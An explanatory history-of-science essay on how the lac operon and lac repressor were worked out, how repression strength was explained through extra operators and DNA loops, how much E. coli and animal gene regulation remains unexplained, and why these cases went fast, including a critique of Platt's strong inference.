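The operon model could also be tested without chemistry. If an operator controls whatever genes lie beside it, lactose genes attached to another operon should respond to that operon's signals. Deleting everything between the two would attach them, but such a deletion usually removes a gene the bacterium cannot live without. Jacob (1965), in *Genetics of the bacterial cell*, described how his group solved this problem by using bacteria with a second copy of the region. They obtained deletions 50 to 80 genes long, some of which joined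 the end of the lactose operon to the beginning of an operon for making purines, the family of bases that includes A and G.

The deletion had removed the lactose operator and part of the z gene, but left the genes for the permease and for a third lactose protein, a transacetylase. Adding an inducer no longer made the cells produce these two proteins, and adding purines now stopped the cells from producing them. This strongly supports the operon, because nothing about digesting lactose suggests that purines should matter.

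When Jacob gave this account in his Nobel lecture, he acknowledged that nobody had isolated a repressor. He expected that "the last word will belong to the chemist" on where the repressor acts.

### Why RNA seemed likely

In their 1961 review, Jacob and Monod guessed that the repressor was RNA. Mark Ptashne, who later isolated the repressor of phage lambda, explained the appeal of the idea in *Irrepressible*, an interview with Gitschier (2015). RNA can pair with a DNA strand of matching sequence, but it was not obvious how a protein could recognise a sequence of bases. As Ptashne remembered it, even Crick strongly doubted that proteins could do this.

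There was also experimental evidence that the repressor was not a protein. *Chapter 11 Repressor and Its Action*, from a book on phage lambda, traces the first suggestion of this to reports that cells make repressor even when treated with inhibitors of protein synthesis. The conclusion follows only if the inhibitor blocks protein synthesis almost completely. A cell turned out to need only about ten copies of the repressor, so even a little remaining synthesis may have been enough to mislead researchers.

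According to Beyreuther's *Chemical Structure and Functional Organization of lac Repressor from Escherichia coli*, the first convincing evidence that the repressor was not RNA came from mutants. Some strains of bacteria can compensate for an amber mutation, which creates the stop codon UAG, because they have an altered transfer RNA that inserts an amino acid at that codon and lets the ribosome finish the chain. This can only help a gene whose messenger RNA is translated into protein. If the i gene's final product were RNA, the altered transfer RNA would make no difference, because the wrong base would still be in the product.

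Two groups found mutants of this kind in the lambda repressor gene in 1962. Suzanne Bourgeois and colleagues found them in the i gene in 1965, as did Benno Müller-Hill in 1966. A cell with such a mutation regained control of its lactose genes when it had the right transfer RNA, which showed that the i gene specifies a protein.

### Ten molecules in a cell

Several people had already tried to extract a repressor and failed. Biochemists usually purify an enzyme by breaking cells open, separating the contents into fractions and checking which fraction carries out the enzyme's reaction. A repressor catalyses nothing, so there was no reaction to follow. It is also scarce, making up less than 0.002 per cent of the protein in the cell (Lewis, 2005, *The lac repressor*).

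At Harvard in the mid-1960s, Walter Gilbert, a physicist whom Watson had drawn into biology, tried to isolate the lac repressor with Müller-Hill, while Ptashne and Nancy Hopkins tried to isolate the lambda repressor. Ptashne recalled racing at 18 hours a day, but he often had dinner at Gilbert's house and talked about the work all evening.

Gilbert and Müller-Hill (1966), in *Isolation of the Lac Repressor*, searched for the repressor by testing for inducer binding, the one thing it should do without DNA present. They put cell extract in a dialysis bag, whose membrane lets small molecules through but holds back proteins, and left the bag in a solution of radioactive IPTG, an inducer. Free IPTG spreads until its concentration is the same inside and outside. If a protein in the bag binds some of it, the bag's contents end up more radioactive than the solution outside.

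The difference is small. Let S be the concentration of binding sites, c the concentration of free IPTG, and K the concentration of free IPTG at which half the sites are full. Then

bound IPTG / free IPTG = S/(K + c)

Ten repressors with four binding sites each, in a cell of about one cubic micrometre, give S ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸ moles per litre. If K is about 10⁻⁶ moles per litre, a realistic figure for IPTG, the excess inside the bag is at most 7 per cent, even with undiluted cell contents and very little IPTG. Halving K would double the excess, so Gilbert and Müller-Hill started with a mutant whose repressor binds the inducer more tightly than usual. They also concentrated the protein, using the bound radioactivity to decide which fractions to keep.

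Gilbert and Müller-Hill measured how much radioactive IPTG was bound after the first steps of purification and estimated from this that a cell contains 8 to 12 repressors, according to EcoliWiki's *Number of molecules per cell*. Each repressor is a tetramer, a group of four identical protein chains. Their paper appeared in December 1966, and Ptashne's paper on the lambda repressor followed in February 1967.

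Muller-Hill, Crapo and Gilbert (1968), in *Mutants that make more lac repressor*, reported mutants that make far more repressor than normal. Lewis credits the isolation to these mutants, but they were reported two years after it. They did provide enough protein for detailed chemistry. Chemists at first counted 347 amino acids in each chain, but when others sequenced the gene, they found that the chemists had missed about a dozen and that the full number is 360.

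### The operator is DNA

The permease and beta-galactosidase bind sugars similar to IPTG, so binding IPTG is not enough to identify a protein as the repressor. In 1967 Gilbert and Müller-Hill checked whether their protein also binds the operator. They mixed radioactive repressor with DNA containing the lac operator and spun the mixture in a centrifuge. DNA molecules are much larger than the repressor and sediment faster, so any repressor attached to DNA travels with it. The radioactivity moved with the DNA, but not when they added IPTG or used DNA from oᶜ mutants, whose damaged operators Jacob and Monod had identified years before in partial diploids.

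Here the genetics and the chemistry confirm each other. The same protein responds to the inducer and to the operator, and the mutations that stop it from binding in the test tube are the ones that stop it from repressing in the cell. The experiment also favoured the diagram in which the repressor acts on DNA over the one in which it acts on the messenger. Ptashne and Hopkins had shown earlier the same year that the lambda repressor binds particular sites in ordinary double-stranded DNA. They tested binding to unfolded DNA because it was feasible, although some people had guessed that DNA would first have to fold into an elaborate shape for a protein to recognise it.

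In 1965 Jacob preferred DNA as the repressor's target, for a reason that turned out to be wrong. He thought the promoter, where the enzyme RNA polymerase starts copying DNA into RNA, lay between the operator and the first gene. The messenger would then contain no copy of the operator for a repressor to act on. But according to Lewis, the centre of the operator is eleven base pairs after the point where copying starts, so the messenger does contain a copy, although the repressor acts on the DNA.

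To find the operator's sequence, Gilbert and Allan Maxam bound the repressor to DNA and used an enzyme to digest all the DNA it did not cover. This left a piece of about 27 base pairs containing every known oᶜ mutation. They published its sequence in 1973. The sequence is nearly symmetrical. Reading outwards from the central base pair on one strand gives almost the same sequence as reading outwards the other way on the opposite strand. This symmetry suits a repressor built from identical parts. John Sadler and Joan Betz later made a perfectly symmetrical operator from two copies of the left half, and the repressor bound it ten times more tightly than the natural one.

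Knowing both sequences did not fully explain how the two molecules interact. Some years later, *lac Repressor Fragments Produced In Vivo and In Vitro* still called the understanding of this interaction "rather poor". Jeffrey Miller and colleagues then surveyed over 4,000 altered repressors. They put the stop codon UAG at one position after another in the i gene and used fourteen different transfer RNAs to insert amino acids there. This gave them 12 or 13 replacements at nearly every position from 2 to 329.

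Most changes in the first 60 amino acids destroyed the repressor's ability to bind DNA, while long stretches elsewhere tolerated almost any change. But as Lewis explains, the survey could not show why a particular change mattered. A repressor may fail to bind DNA because the changed amino acid normally touches the DNA, or because the whole chain now folds badly. A repressor that ignores the inducer may be unable to bind it, or may bind it and fail to change shape. Deciding between these explanations requires a three-dimensional structure. When Lewis told Gilbert that he meant to determine one, Gilbert replied that "bigger men than you have tried" (quoted by Bradford in *The lac Operon*). Lewis and his colleagues published the structure, with and without DNA and inducer, in 1996, thirty years after the repressor's isolation.

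### Control by switching on

The model's larger mistake was to claim that all such control is negative. Ellis Englesberg studied how *E. coli* digests another sugar, arabinose, in a laboratory in Pittsburgh. Herbert Boyer recalled joining the laboratory as a student in 1958 in an interview with Gitschier (2009), *Wonderful Life*.

Englesberg found a regulatory gene, called C, that behaves in the opposite way to i. A bacterium that loses i makes the lactose enzymes all the time, while one that loses C cannot make the arabinose enzymes even if arabinose is present. A working copy of C on a separate piece of DNA restores the cell's ability to make them, so C makes a product that moves through the cell. In 1965 Englesberg and his colleagues concluded that this product switches the genes on, a mechanism called positive control.

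The idea met with scepticism. A supporter of repression could suppose that some other gene makes a repressor of the arabinose enzymes, and that the product of C merely inactivates this repressor. Losing C would then leave the genes off, as Englesberg observed. If so, a further mutation that destroyed the hidden repressor should make C unnecessary. But no such repressor gene turned up, and the hypothesis had little in its favour except that it saved the general rule. In his lecture at the end of 1965, Jacob still described the regulation of protein synthesis as seemingly negative, although he was willing to accept a positive mechanism for the copying of DNA.

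The lac operon itself then turned out to need an activator. Monod had long resisted this kind of control, but some of the evidence for it came from his own work. In 1965 Richard Makman and Earl Sutherland reported that *E. coli* growing on glucose contains less cyclic AMP, a small molecule. Three years later Agnes Ullmann and Monod, and separately Robert Perlman and Ira Pastan, added cyclic AMP to bacteria growing with glucose and found that it almost completely removed glucose's effect on the synthesis of beta-galactosidase.

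Cyclic AMP works by binding to a protein called CAP or CRP. Together they attach to the DNA beside the lac promoter and help RNA polymerase bind there. Biologists still disagreed in the 1980s about how they help (Amouyal, 2014, *From adjacent activation in Escherichia coli and DNA cyclization to eukaryotic enhancers*). Some thought that CAP touches the polymerase, others that it bends the DNA or keeps the polymerase away from a second, unproductive starting place. A single small contact between CAP and the polymerase proved to be responsible.

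With both controls in place, the operon responds to two sugars at once:

| Sugars present | Repressor | CAP with cyclic AMP | Lactose enzymes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose only | on the operator | mostly absent | almost none |
| Neither | on the operator | beside the promoter | almost none |
| Glucose and lactose | mostly off the operator | mostly absent | few |
| Lactose only | off the operator | beside the promoter | many |

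The third row explains much of Monod's two-phase growth, but not all of it, because glucose also hinders lactose from entering the cell. Biologists could add the effect of glucose to the 1961 model without removing anything Jacob and Monod had drawn.

### How strongly ten repressors repress

According to Lewis, a cell contains a few molecules of each lactose protein without lactose and several thousand with it, so the repressor reduces production roughly a thousandfold. The cell needs those few molecules to respond to lactose, because the natural inducer is allolactose, a close relative that beta-galactosidase makes from lactose in a side reaction.

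Can ten repressors and one operator produce a thousandfold effect? If production is proportional to the fraction of time the operator is free, the repression, meaning the unrepressed rate divided by the repressed rate, is

1 + [R]/K_D

where [R] is the concentration of repressor and K_D its dissociation constant for the operator (*Evolutionary Potential of a Duplicated Repressor-Operator Pair* uses this form). Ten molecules in a bacterium come to about 10⁻⁸ moles per litre. Lewis cites a K_D of 10⁻¹³ measured in a test tube with little salt, which gives a repression of 100,000, far too much. IPTG weakens the binding about a thousandfold, and the formula would then still give a repression of 100, so the inducer would hardly work.

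The test-tube figure misleads partly because a cell contains more salt, and partly because the operator has competition. A repressor also sticks weakly to DNA of any sequence, and the chromosome has millions of places for it to do so. Suppose that all R repressors are always on DNA somewhere, and that there are N ordinary sites. Compare the arrangements with a repressor on the operator to those without. Any of the R repressors can be the one on the operator, and it can bind with either of its two DNA-binding ends, which gives a factor of 2R. Taking it away from the ordinary sites leaves fewer ways to arrange the rest, by a factor of about R/N for identical repressors, or 1/N for each repressor counted separately. Finally, the operator binds more strongly than an ordinary site by an energy E, which is negative, and this favours the operator by exp(−E/kT), where kT is the typical energy of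 thermal motion. The repression is therefore

1 + (2R/N) exp(−E/kT)

Take R = 10, N = 4.6 million (one site for each base pair of the chromosome) and E = −15.3 kT, a value biophysicists commonly use for the main lac operator. Then 2R/N is about 1/230,000 and exp(15.3) is about 4.4 million, so

1 + 4,400,000/230,000 ≈ 20

The formula also explains the inducer's effect. If IPTG weakens the binding between repressor and operator a thousandfold, 19 becomes 0.019 and the repression falls to 1.02, so the genes are almost fully on. The twentyfold figure is not an independent prediction, because researchers estimate E by measuring repression in cells with a single operator. Still, it shows that the observed repression is about fifty times what one operator provides.

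### The other two operators

The missing factor comes from two more operators, which Müller-Hill's group identified in 1977. One, O2, is inside the beta-galactosidase gene, about 400 base pairs beyond the start of copying. The other, O3, is 82 base pairs before the start, at the end of the i gene. The repressor binds both more weakly than it binds the main operator, O1. A repressor on either of them does not keep RNA polymerase off the promoter.

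Most biologists took the extra operators, O2 and O3, for evolutionary leftovers. Amouyal reports early genetic evidence that a second operator had a weak effect, but another group could not reproduce it and it went unpublished. Experimenters also often used strains that overproduce the repressor, which hid the effect. They reasoned that the extra sites would have a visible effect only if there was enough repressor to fill them. When researchers instead worked with close to the natural number of repressors, about ten per cell, they found that O2 and O3 together strengthen repression by a factor of 72. Multiplying this by the twentyfold effect of O1 gives 1,440, in line with the roughly thousandfold repression in normal cells.

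The extra operators work because a repressor can bind two of them at once, with the DNA between them forming a loop. If it detaches from O1 while still attached to O2 or O3, it stays close by and soon binds O1 again. In the 1980s Amouyal and her colleagues detected such loops directly. Pieces of DNA with two operators moved abnormally through a gel when the repressor joined the operators, and the group saw loops of up to 2,000 base pairs under the electron microscope.

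The overproducing strains had hidden all this because, when repressor is plentiful, a separate molecule occupies each operator and few loops form. Loops are also not needed then, because at a hundred times the normal amount of repressor, R is 1,000 and the formula gives a repression of about 1,900 from O1 alone.

Without loops, a cell would need about 520 repressors to achieve thousandfold repression at O1. If the inducer then weakened the repressor's binding a thousandfold, repression would still be twofold, and the cell would make its enzymes at only half speed. A loop depends on two contacts, and the inducer weakens both, so the cell can have tight repression and nearly full induction with only ten repressors. *Self-consistent theory of transcriptional control in complex regulatory architectures* models the activator, CRP, as bending the DNA in a way that makes the loop between O1 and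 O3 easier to form, so the protein that switches the genes on also helps the repressor keep them off.

Jacob and Monod thus had the connections between i, the inducer, the operator and the enzymes right by 1961, but explaining the strength of the repression took about three more decades. Some of the quantities were still a problem after that. Oehler, Alberti and Müller-Hill (2006), in *Induction of the lac promoter in the absence of DNA loops*, took up a mismatch known for decades. In living cells, enzyme production rises along an S-shaped curve as the inducer dose increases, but in the test tube the repressor's release from the operator does not follow such a curve. In 2026, *LacI strikes a balance between stability and inducibility* was still measuring how strongly repressor variants bind in living bacteria, from the amount of beta-galactosidase.

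## How long each took, and what stayed slow

Biologists finished the codon table in 1966, thirteen years after the double helix and five years after poly-U. Nirenberg, Khorana and others assigned nearly all the codons in those last five years. Nobody had assigned any before then, so someone counting deciphered codons in April 1961 would have seen no progress. If the count starts with Avery's experiments on DNA in 1944, the work took twenty-two years.

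The lac operon has even more starting points. Jacob and Monod published their full model in 1961, four years after the first matings with Pardee but twenty-one years after Monod's first two-phase growth curves. Bradford starts in 1947, with Monod's observation that *E. coli* uses lactose only when there is no glucose. Simas and colleagues start in the 1950s, with the colour test for beta-galactosidase. One could even start in 1900, with Frédéric Diénert. According to Blaiseau and Holmes, he grew yeast on galactose until it could ferment that sugar, then moved it to glucose and found that it partly lost the ability. He did not mix the two sugars, so he never saw growth in two phases, but he had seen the suppression that causes it.

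The four or five years cover only the work done once the tools were ready. By 1957 the Paris group already had the colour test, the thiogalactosides, the constitutive mutants and a way to map genes by the minute. Nirenberg and Matthaei likewise used methods and an enzyme that other laboratories had developed in the 1950s. To predict how long an unsolved problem will take, one would have to know whether its tools are ready, as they were in 1957, or still have to be developed, as in 1940. That is much easier to tell afterwards.

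### Where to stop the clock

The end point matters as much. For the lac operon, it could be a correct diagram of which part controls which, the isolation of the repressor, or the determination of the repressor's three-dimensional structure. The table gives the number of years to each.

| Starting point | Diagram (1961) | Repressor isolated (1966) | Repressor's structure (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|
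| Two-phase growth (1940) | 21 | 26 | 56 |
| Lactose and glucose (1947) | 14 | 19 | 49 |
| First matings (1957) | 4 | 9 | 39 |

A stricter end point is predicting how much protein a cell will make at a given dose of inducer. Biotechnologists would like to be able to do this, because they often put a useful gene under lac control and switch it on with the inducer IPTG. In 2023, Simas and colleagues still called the relation between the dose and the amount of protein "surprisingly elusive" across a broad range of conditions.

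Part of the difficulty is that the repressor responds to the IPTG inside the cell, while the experimenter sets the concentration outside. IPTG can enter through the permease or by diffusing across the membrane, and earlier models rarely included both. In the model that Simas and colleagues built, diffusion contributed almost nothing, and the permease made the two concentrations equal within seconds. But they assumed a fixed number of permease molecules per unit of cell surface. In a normal cell, the operon encodes the permease, so the amount of permease rises with the inducer.

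The genetic code has a much clearer end point than the lac operon. Its table has sixty-four entries, and anyone can see whether some are blank, so historians disagree about the date of completion by only a year or two. Nobody has a comparable list for the control of a gene, and a diagram that satisfies a geneticist may be of little use to an engineer who needs to know the dose.

The twenty-one-year figure for the operon is also flawed because the 1961 model did not explain why bacteria use glucose first, which was the question Monod's growth curves had raised. The quick success was on the part of the problem he had chosen to pursue. According to Blaiseau and Holmes, he published no experiments directly on the glucose question in the 1950s, although he still considered it one of the most important parts of the problem. He returned to it with Agnes Ullmann in the last ten years of his life,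 and their final article on it appeared after his death in 1976.

### The rest of the bacterium

*E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, and biologists have studied it more than any other bacterium. Even so, *Deciphering the regulatory genome of Escherichia coli* (Ireland, Beeler and colleagues, 2020) estimated that nobody knew how the cell regulates about 65 per cent of its promoters. *The Environment-Dependent Regulatory Landscape of the E. coli Genome* (Röschinger, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found no description of regulation in the databases for roughly 60 per cent of the genes. *Illuminating the Regulatory Dark Matter of E. coli* (Röschinger, 2026) reported that biologists still do not know which proteins, if any, control most of the genes.

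One of these figures is for promoters and the others are for genes, so they do not show a steady decline in ignorance. *Dynamics of bacterial operons during genome-wide stresses is influenced by premature terminations* counts operons and single genes separately. Biologists know of at least one regulatory protein for 422 of the 833 operons and for 483 of the roughly 2,000 genes outside operons, or about 32 per cent of the two groups combined. For about 35 per cent of *E. coli* genes, even the function is poorly characterised, according to *Revisiting the y-ome of Escherichia coli* (Moore, Caspi and colleagues, 2024).

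Ireland and colleagues suspect that many promoters with no known regulation would respond under the right conditions, and that promoters with no regulation at all are uncommon. To find out, they developed a method that resembles the Paris group's search for operator mutants but covers every position in about a hundred promoters at once.

They make many mutated copies of each promoter and attach to each copy a short identifying sequence, which the cell copies into RNA. They then sequence both the DNA and the RNA. If a mutated promoter yields more RNA than usual for the amount of its DNA, the mutation has probably damaged a site where a repressor binds. For each position in the promoter they calculate

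I = Σ p(m, e) log₂ [p(m, e) / (p(m) p(e))]

where m records whether the base at that position has mutated, e records whether a sequence came from RNA or from DNA, and the sum runs over all four combinations. If mutating the base makes no difference to how much RNA the cell makes, m and e are independent. The fraction is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is I. A cluster of positions with a high I is probably a binding site. The researchers then use a synthetic copy of the site as bait to pull out the protein that binds it from a cell extract.

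They tried this on 113 genes, including fifteen chosen as a check because their regulation was already at least partly understood. The method fully recovered the known sites in eleven of the fifteen. Across the whole set, 34 promoters showed no binding site for a regulatory protein, and another 18 showed no sign of activity. They found at least one new site in 48 promoters, but could identify a protein that binds there in only 23 of these.

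The most common regulated design, with 26 examples, was a single site for a repressor, much as Jacob and Monod had drawn it, so in that respect the lac operon was a good guide to the rest of the bacterium. But researchers who know that a promoter probably has one repressor still have to find out which protein it is and what signal removes it. Monod knew from the start that the signal was lactose, whereas researchers who begin with an unfamiliar gene have to guess what to feed the cells or do to them.

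Röschinger and colleagues therefore grew bacteria with 119 mutated promoters under 39 conditions, including different sugars, antibiotics, lack of oxygen and a sudden dose of salt. The sites that activate the arabinose genes appeared only when the bacteria grew on arabinose. In *yjbJ*, a gene of unknown function, binding sites appeared in 8 of the 39 conditions. Another gene has a site very similar to one of these, so the same protein probably activates both genes, but the group could not identify the protein. One likely reason for such failures is that breaking the cells open to extract a protein can destroy the conditions it needs to bind.

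Explanations of gene regulation are scarcer than data about it. At Washington University in St. Louis, Yichao Han and colleagues measured how 1,372 *E. coli* promoters respond to disturbances in each of 183 regulatory proteins, about 250,000 combinations in all. WashU says such an experiment takes about two weeks. But a promoter may respond because the protein binds to it or because the protein controls another gene whose product does, so each response still needs an explanation.

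Counting unexplained genes may also make biologists' understanding look worse than it is. In *The transcriptional regulatory network of the Escherichia coli MG1655 reference strain*, Bajpe, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 584 measurements of gene activity and found 115 groups of genes whose activity rises and falls together. These groups account for 75 per cent of the variation, and the researchers linked 77 of them to known regulators. Only 32 per cent of the genes belong to any group, but their activity varies more than that of the rest. So biologists can say a good deal about the largest changes in gene activity without knowing how the cell controls most of its genes.

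### From *E. coli* to the elephant

*Happy 100 Jacques Monod* (Zimmer, 2010) recalls Monod's remark that what is true for *E. coli* is true for the elephant. He was nearly right about the genetic code, since Caskey and Marshall found essentially the same code in a toad and a mammal. He was right about the control of genes only in general terms. Animal cells also have proteins that bind to DNA and make genes more or less active, but their control is far more complicated.

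Biologists took a long time to agree on how far the Paris model applied. In an interview with Web of Stories, a member of the Paris group recalled that too many people had favoured extending it to higher organisms, which led too many to oppose it.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* reports that humans have around 20,000 genes and hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of enhancers, which are stretches of DNA where regulatory proteins gather to activate a gene. One gene may respond to many enhancers, and one enhancer may act on many genes. As of 2026, biologists still don't know where all the enhancers are, let alone which genes they control. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist in Edinburgh, told the magazine that this was embarrassing 25 years after the Human Genome Project.

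Distance is one obstacle. In the lac operon, the farthest operator is about 400 base pairs from where copying starts. An enhancer can be millions of bases from its gene, with other genes in between, so locating an enhancer isn't enough to identify the gene it controls. The protein cohesin brings the two together by pulling the DNA into a loop. The regulatory proteins then form a loose cluster that changes constantly and differs even between cells of the same type. Gilbert and Müller-Hill could isolate a repressor that does the same thing in every cell, but a cluster like this may contain nothing as stable to purify.

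Combinations are a greater obstacle. Most enhancers need several regulatory proteins at once, and the same protein may activate a gene in one type of cell and suppress it in another. Suppose that an animal had only the 183 regulatory proteins of Han's experiment. Testing them singly on one enhancer would take 183 trials, but testing every set of three would take

(183 × 182 × 181) / (3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 1,000,000

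trials, and the answer might be different in muscle and in skin. Karen Adelman, who studies gene regulation at Harvard Medical School, contrasts this with bacteria, where a particular signal tends to turn a gene on or off. The difference is partly one of degree, because the lac operon already combines two signals, the presence of lactose and the absence of glucose.

Human cells also pack some of their DNA so tightly that regulatory proteins can hardly reach it, and they can block or rearrange a messenger RNA after making it. So an experimenter who finds the right regulatory proteins and enhancer may still predict the wrong amount of protein.

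Some biologists hope to get round the complexity with AI models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, which learn from large collections of genomic data to predict the effects of changes in DNA. Bickmore expects AlphaGenome to be useful but limited, because data are missing on the body's many cell types and how they change during development. Even a model that predicted well would not by itself reverse engineer the genome, because it would not explain what the parts do. Bickmore is still optimistic that people can understand gene regulation, and thinks the field has "got a handle on it now" and is converging on a common framework, though many details are missing.

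### Why these two cases come to mind

People cite the code and the lac operon as examples of rapid progress because the progress was rapid. The two cases prove that biologists can sometimes work out a complicated natural system within a few years, but they say little about how often this happens. Suppose that a fraction f of all problems yield quickly, and that people are r times as likely to remember a quick success as a slow one. Among the remembered cases, the fraction of quick ones is

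rf / (rf + 1 − f)

With invented figures of f = 0.05 and r = 50, this comes to 2.5/3.45, so quick successes would make up 72 per cent of the cases people remember but only 5 per cent of all problems.

This objection is weaker for the code than for the operon. All known life uses the code or a close variant of it, so textbooks would describe it even if it had taken fifty years to decipher. The lac operon is one of hundreds in *E. coli*, and it became the standard example partly because it was easy to work with.

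Selection also affects what scientists study. *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?* measures how the literature on baker's yeast divides among its genes. About 230 genes account for some 45 per cent of it, and about 600 have never been the subject of a dedicated article. Until the late 1990s, the literature on little-known genes grew faster than the literature on other genes. Growth in the literature on little-known genes then slowed and turned negative, even though the complete genome had been available since 1996. The discovery of functions for these genes has fallen back to about its 1980 level.

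A fairer estimate of how often such work succeeds would start from problems chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. The promoters that Ireland and colleagues studied come fairly close, although the group favoured genes whose protein levels vary widely between conditions, which are more likely to be regulated. Excluding the fifteen promoters it used as a check, the group found binding sites in about half and could name a regulatory protein for fewer than a quarter. Ireland's group divided its effort among all the promoters at once, whereas the Paris group concentrated on very few genes for years, so a laboratory that worked on a single promoter would probably do better.

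## Why the work went fast: the proposed causes tested

People have attributed the speed of this work to the simplicity of the problems, good method, the scientists themselves and luck. We can test each explanation against the historical record. A supposed cause was unnecessary if the work went fast without it, and it was not enough on its own if it was present for years without progress.

### The problems themselves

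When the coding problem arose in 1953, chemists knew the four bases, and Watson and Crick soon had a list of the twenty amino acids. Deciphering the code therefore meant matching two known sets. Jacob and Monod started the lactose work without a list of parts and had to infer the repressor and the operator from their effects, yet they reached their full model four years after the first matings. Their mutants let them alter a part without knowing what it was made of, whereas Gamow knew every base and amino acid but had no way to change one and see what happened.

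The genetic code's small, finite size also helped, but only once Nirenberg's group could test codons one at a time and tell how many were left. Size alone doesn't explain the speed, because the code was just as small in 1953.

Cell extracts that still make protein were essential for assigning codons but hardly mattered for the operon model, because the Paris group experimented on living bacteria. Isolating the operon's parts proved much harder. Mark Ptashne told Gitschier that solving the repressor problem had seemed the only reason to go into science. He still chose an easier project for his doctorate, because some of the best people in the world had tried to solve it and failed. Later he was struck by how easily they had given up.

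Nirenberg's early work shows how much a clear outcome helps. He spent about a year and a half on penicillinase, with little result, before he and Matthaei began to measure radioactive amino acids. In interviews collected in the Office of NIH History's *Synthetic RNA and the Poly-U Experiments, 1959-1961*, he recalled jumping for joy when RNA from ribosomes at first gave only about 30 counts above background. Poly-U raised the count for phenylalanine about nine-hundredfold. However, two other laboratories found that poly-A gave no product at all, a result that was equally clear but wrong. Biologists also learned little about how strongly the repressor works from tests that only distinguish on from off, and they took three more decades to explain its strength.

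Because nearly all life shares one code, Brenner could pool protein sequences from different species, and researchers could use mutants of a tobacco virus to confirm codons worked out with bacterial extracts. But Nirenberg's group did not need the code to be universal to decipher it in *E. coli*, and tested other species only after finishing the table. Universality did more to make the answer useful than to speed up the work, because one codon table served for almost every organism. A biologist who understood the lac operon still had to find out which protein controlled the next gene they studied.

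### Platt's "strong inference"

In *Strong Inference* (1964), John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, argued that some sciences were advancing perhaps ten times as fast as others. His chief examples were molecular biology and high-energy physics. He called advantages such as tractable problems, able people and large grants "important but inadequate" as explanations, and thought the main cause was a method that these fields taught and used systematically. Scientists list several hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes will each exclude at least one of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt compared this to climbing a tree, with each experiment's result determining which branch to take at a fork. He took the idea of working with several hypotheses at once from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who thought that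 a scientist with only one becomes attached to it, as a parent does to a child.

Some of the best experiments of the period fit this description. The mating experiment of Pardee, Jacob and Monod would have counted against separate z and i genes if the recipients had never made the enzyme, and against a repressor if they had never stopped making it. Brenner, Jacob and Meselson tested whether new phage protein appeared on old or new ribosomes, and either result would have ruled out a theory.

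The poly-U experiment fits this explanation badly. If none of the twenty mixtures had responded, Nirenberg and Matthaei would have learned little, because their assay might have missed the product, as it did with poly-A. Nirenberg had collected whatever synthetic RNAs he could get, and he remembered testing what they coded for as "the most obvious thing in the world", not as a feat of reasoning.

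Platt had little evidence that molecular biologists used his method more than other scientists. He admitted that every field can point to a few decisive experiments, so he relied on impressions of daily practice. He wrote that Crick and Brenner's blackboards in Cambridge often showed a new result, two or three possible explanations, and experiments to choose between them. He added that Jacob and Monod's papers were celebrated for their "logical density".

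He also described a quarrel at a conference in Boulder, Colorado, in 1958. Leo Szilard told the audience that learning how cells make proteins could take fifty years if researchers did stupid experiments and finished one a year. But if they stopped to think, they would find only about five possible ways, and a few experiments would distinguish them.

Following Szilard's advice on designing experiments saves a lot of time only when the list of hypotheses is long. An experiment with two outcomes can at best halve the list, so k experiments can distinguish at most 2ᵏ hypotheses. Five hypotheses need three experiments, because two can distinguish only four, while eliminating them one at a time takes at most four experiments. Fifty hypotheses need six experiments, compared with up to forty-nine if they are eliminated one at a time. But scientists with a long list have less reason to believe that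 the right answer is on it.

In both projects, most people overlooked an important possibility. Before 1960, few who thought about protein synthesis considered a short-lived messenger, and Monod refused for years to consider that a protein might switch genes on. In *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001) object more generally that nobody can list every alternative. They add that Platt never showed that the successful sciences use his method more often, and that his own historical examples, described more accurately, do not show scientists using it.

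Another of their objections, which comes from the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, is that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone. A surprising result may come from a wrong assumption or a slip in the procedure. Ptashne gave Gitschier an example. Around the time he finished college in 1961, he seemed to have disproved Jacob and Monod, which delighted the two senior biologists he was working for, but it turned out that he had mixed up the tubes.

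McDonald (1992), in *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?*, reviews an experiment on reasoning. Subjects who made strong tests were much less likely to find the truth, or come close to it, than subjects who made simple tests of a single false hypothesis. The experiment was quite different from years of laboratory research, so it is better evidence against the claim that strong inference guarantees success than against using the method.

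Platt expected understanding to grow about ten times faster in almost every field if scientists adopted strong inference. According to *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference*, *Science* reprinted his paper in 1965, and the biologist who wrote that article gives the paper to every new member of the laboratory. Yet biologists still cannot say what controls most genes in *E. coli*. Science 2.0's *Strong inference and distinction between soft and hard science part II* suggests a reason: physicists did well partly because they had simple phenomena, plenty of money and bright recruits. It cites molecular biology as the best evidence that simple subjects bring success, because the field has since moved from something like chemistry to something more obviously biological.

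Platt conceded that the nature of the two fields had contributed, along with leaders such as Szilard and Delbrück. Method and subject also overlap as explanations, because scientists choose their subjects. In the Boulder quarrel, Cyrus Levinthal told the others to study the simplest system that had the properties they cared about. Delbrück had done this when he chose phages over fruit flies, as had the Paris group when it concentrated on lactose rather than maltose.

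### Repetition and independent checks

Nirenberg's filters made each experiment several times faster. Phage geneticists' work was even easier, because they could test many millions of viruses on a single plate.

Trials that are easy to repeat speed up the work when one trial already settles something, but they achieve little if each one answers the wrong question. Gamow and Ycas ran a computer for hundreds of hours without finding the code. Miller's group made more than 4,000 altered repressors and learned which amino acids matter, but not why. The experiment with heavy ribosomes settled its question even though it depended on isotopes that took others a year and a half to purify.

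Nirenberg's work on tobacco mosaic virus shows what could go wrong without a second method. While Matthaei was testing poly-U in Bethesda, Nirenberg was in Berkeley with Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat and Akira Tsugita, studying the protein that bacterial extracts make from the virus's RNA. The three men reported that it was the virus's coat protein, and later had to retract the claim. Tsugita had separated the protein's fragments on a column. He knew where the fragments of the coat protein should come off, so he analysed only those portions and threw away what came between them. The extract was translating the viral RNA, but into a different protein. Nirenberg concluded that he was responsible for every part of a paper that carried his name.

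A calculation with an invented error rate shows what an independent check is worth. Suppose that 5 in 100 experiments mislead. A chain of six steps is then right throughout with a probability of

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

so about a quarter of such chains go wrong somewhere. Now suppose that scientists accept a step only if two independent methods agree. Both methods mislead at once in 0.05² = 0.0025 of cases, and the chance of an error anywhere in six accepted steps falls below 2 per cent.

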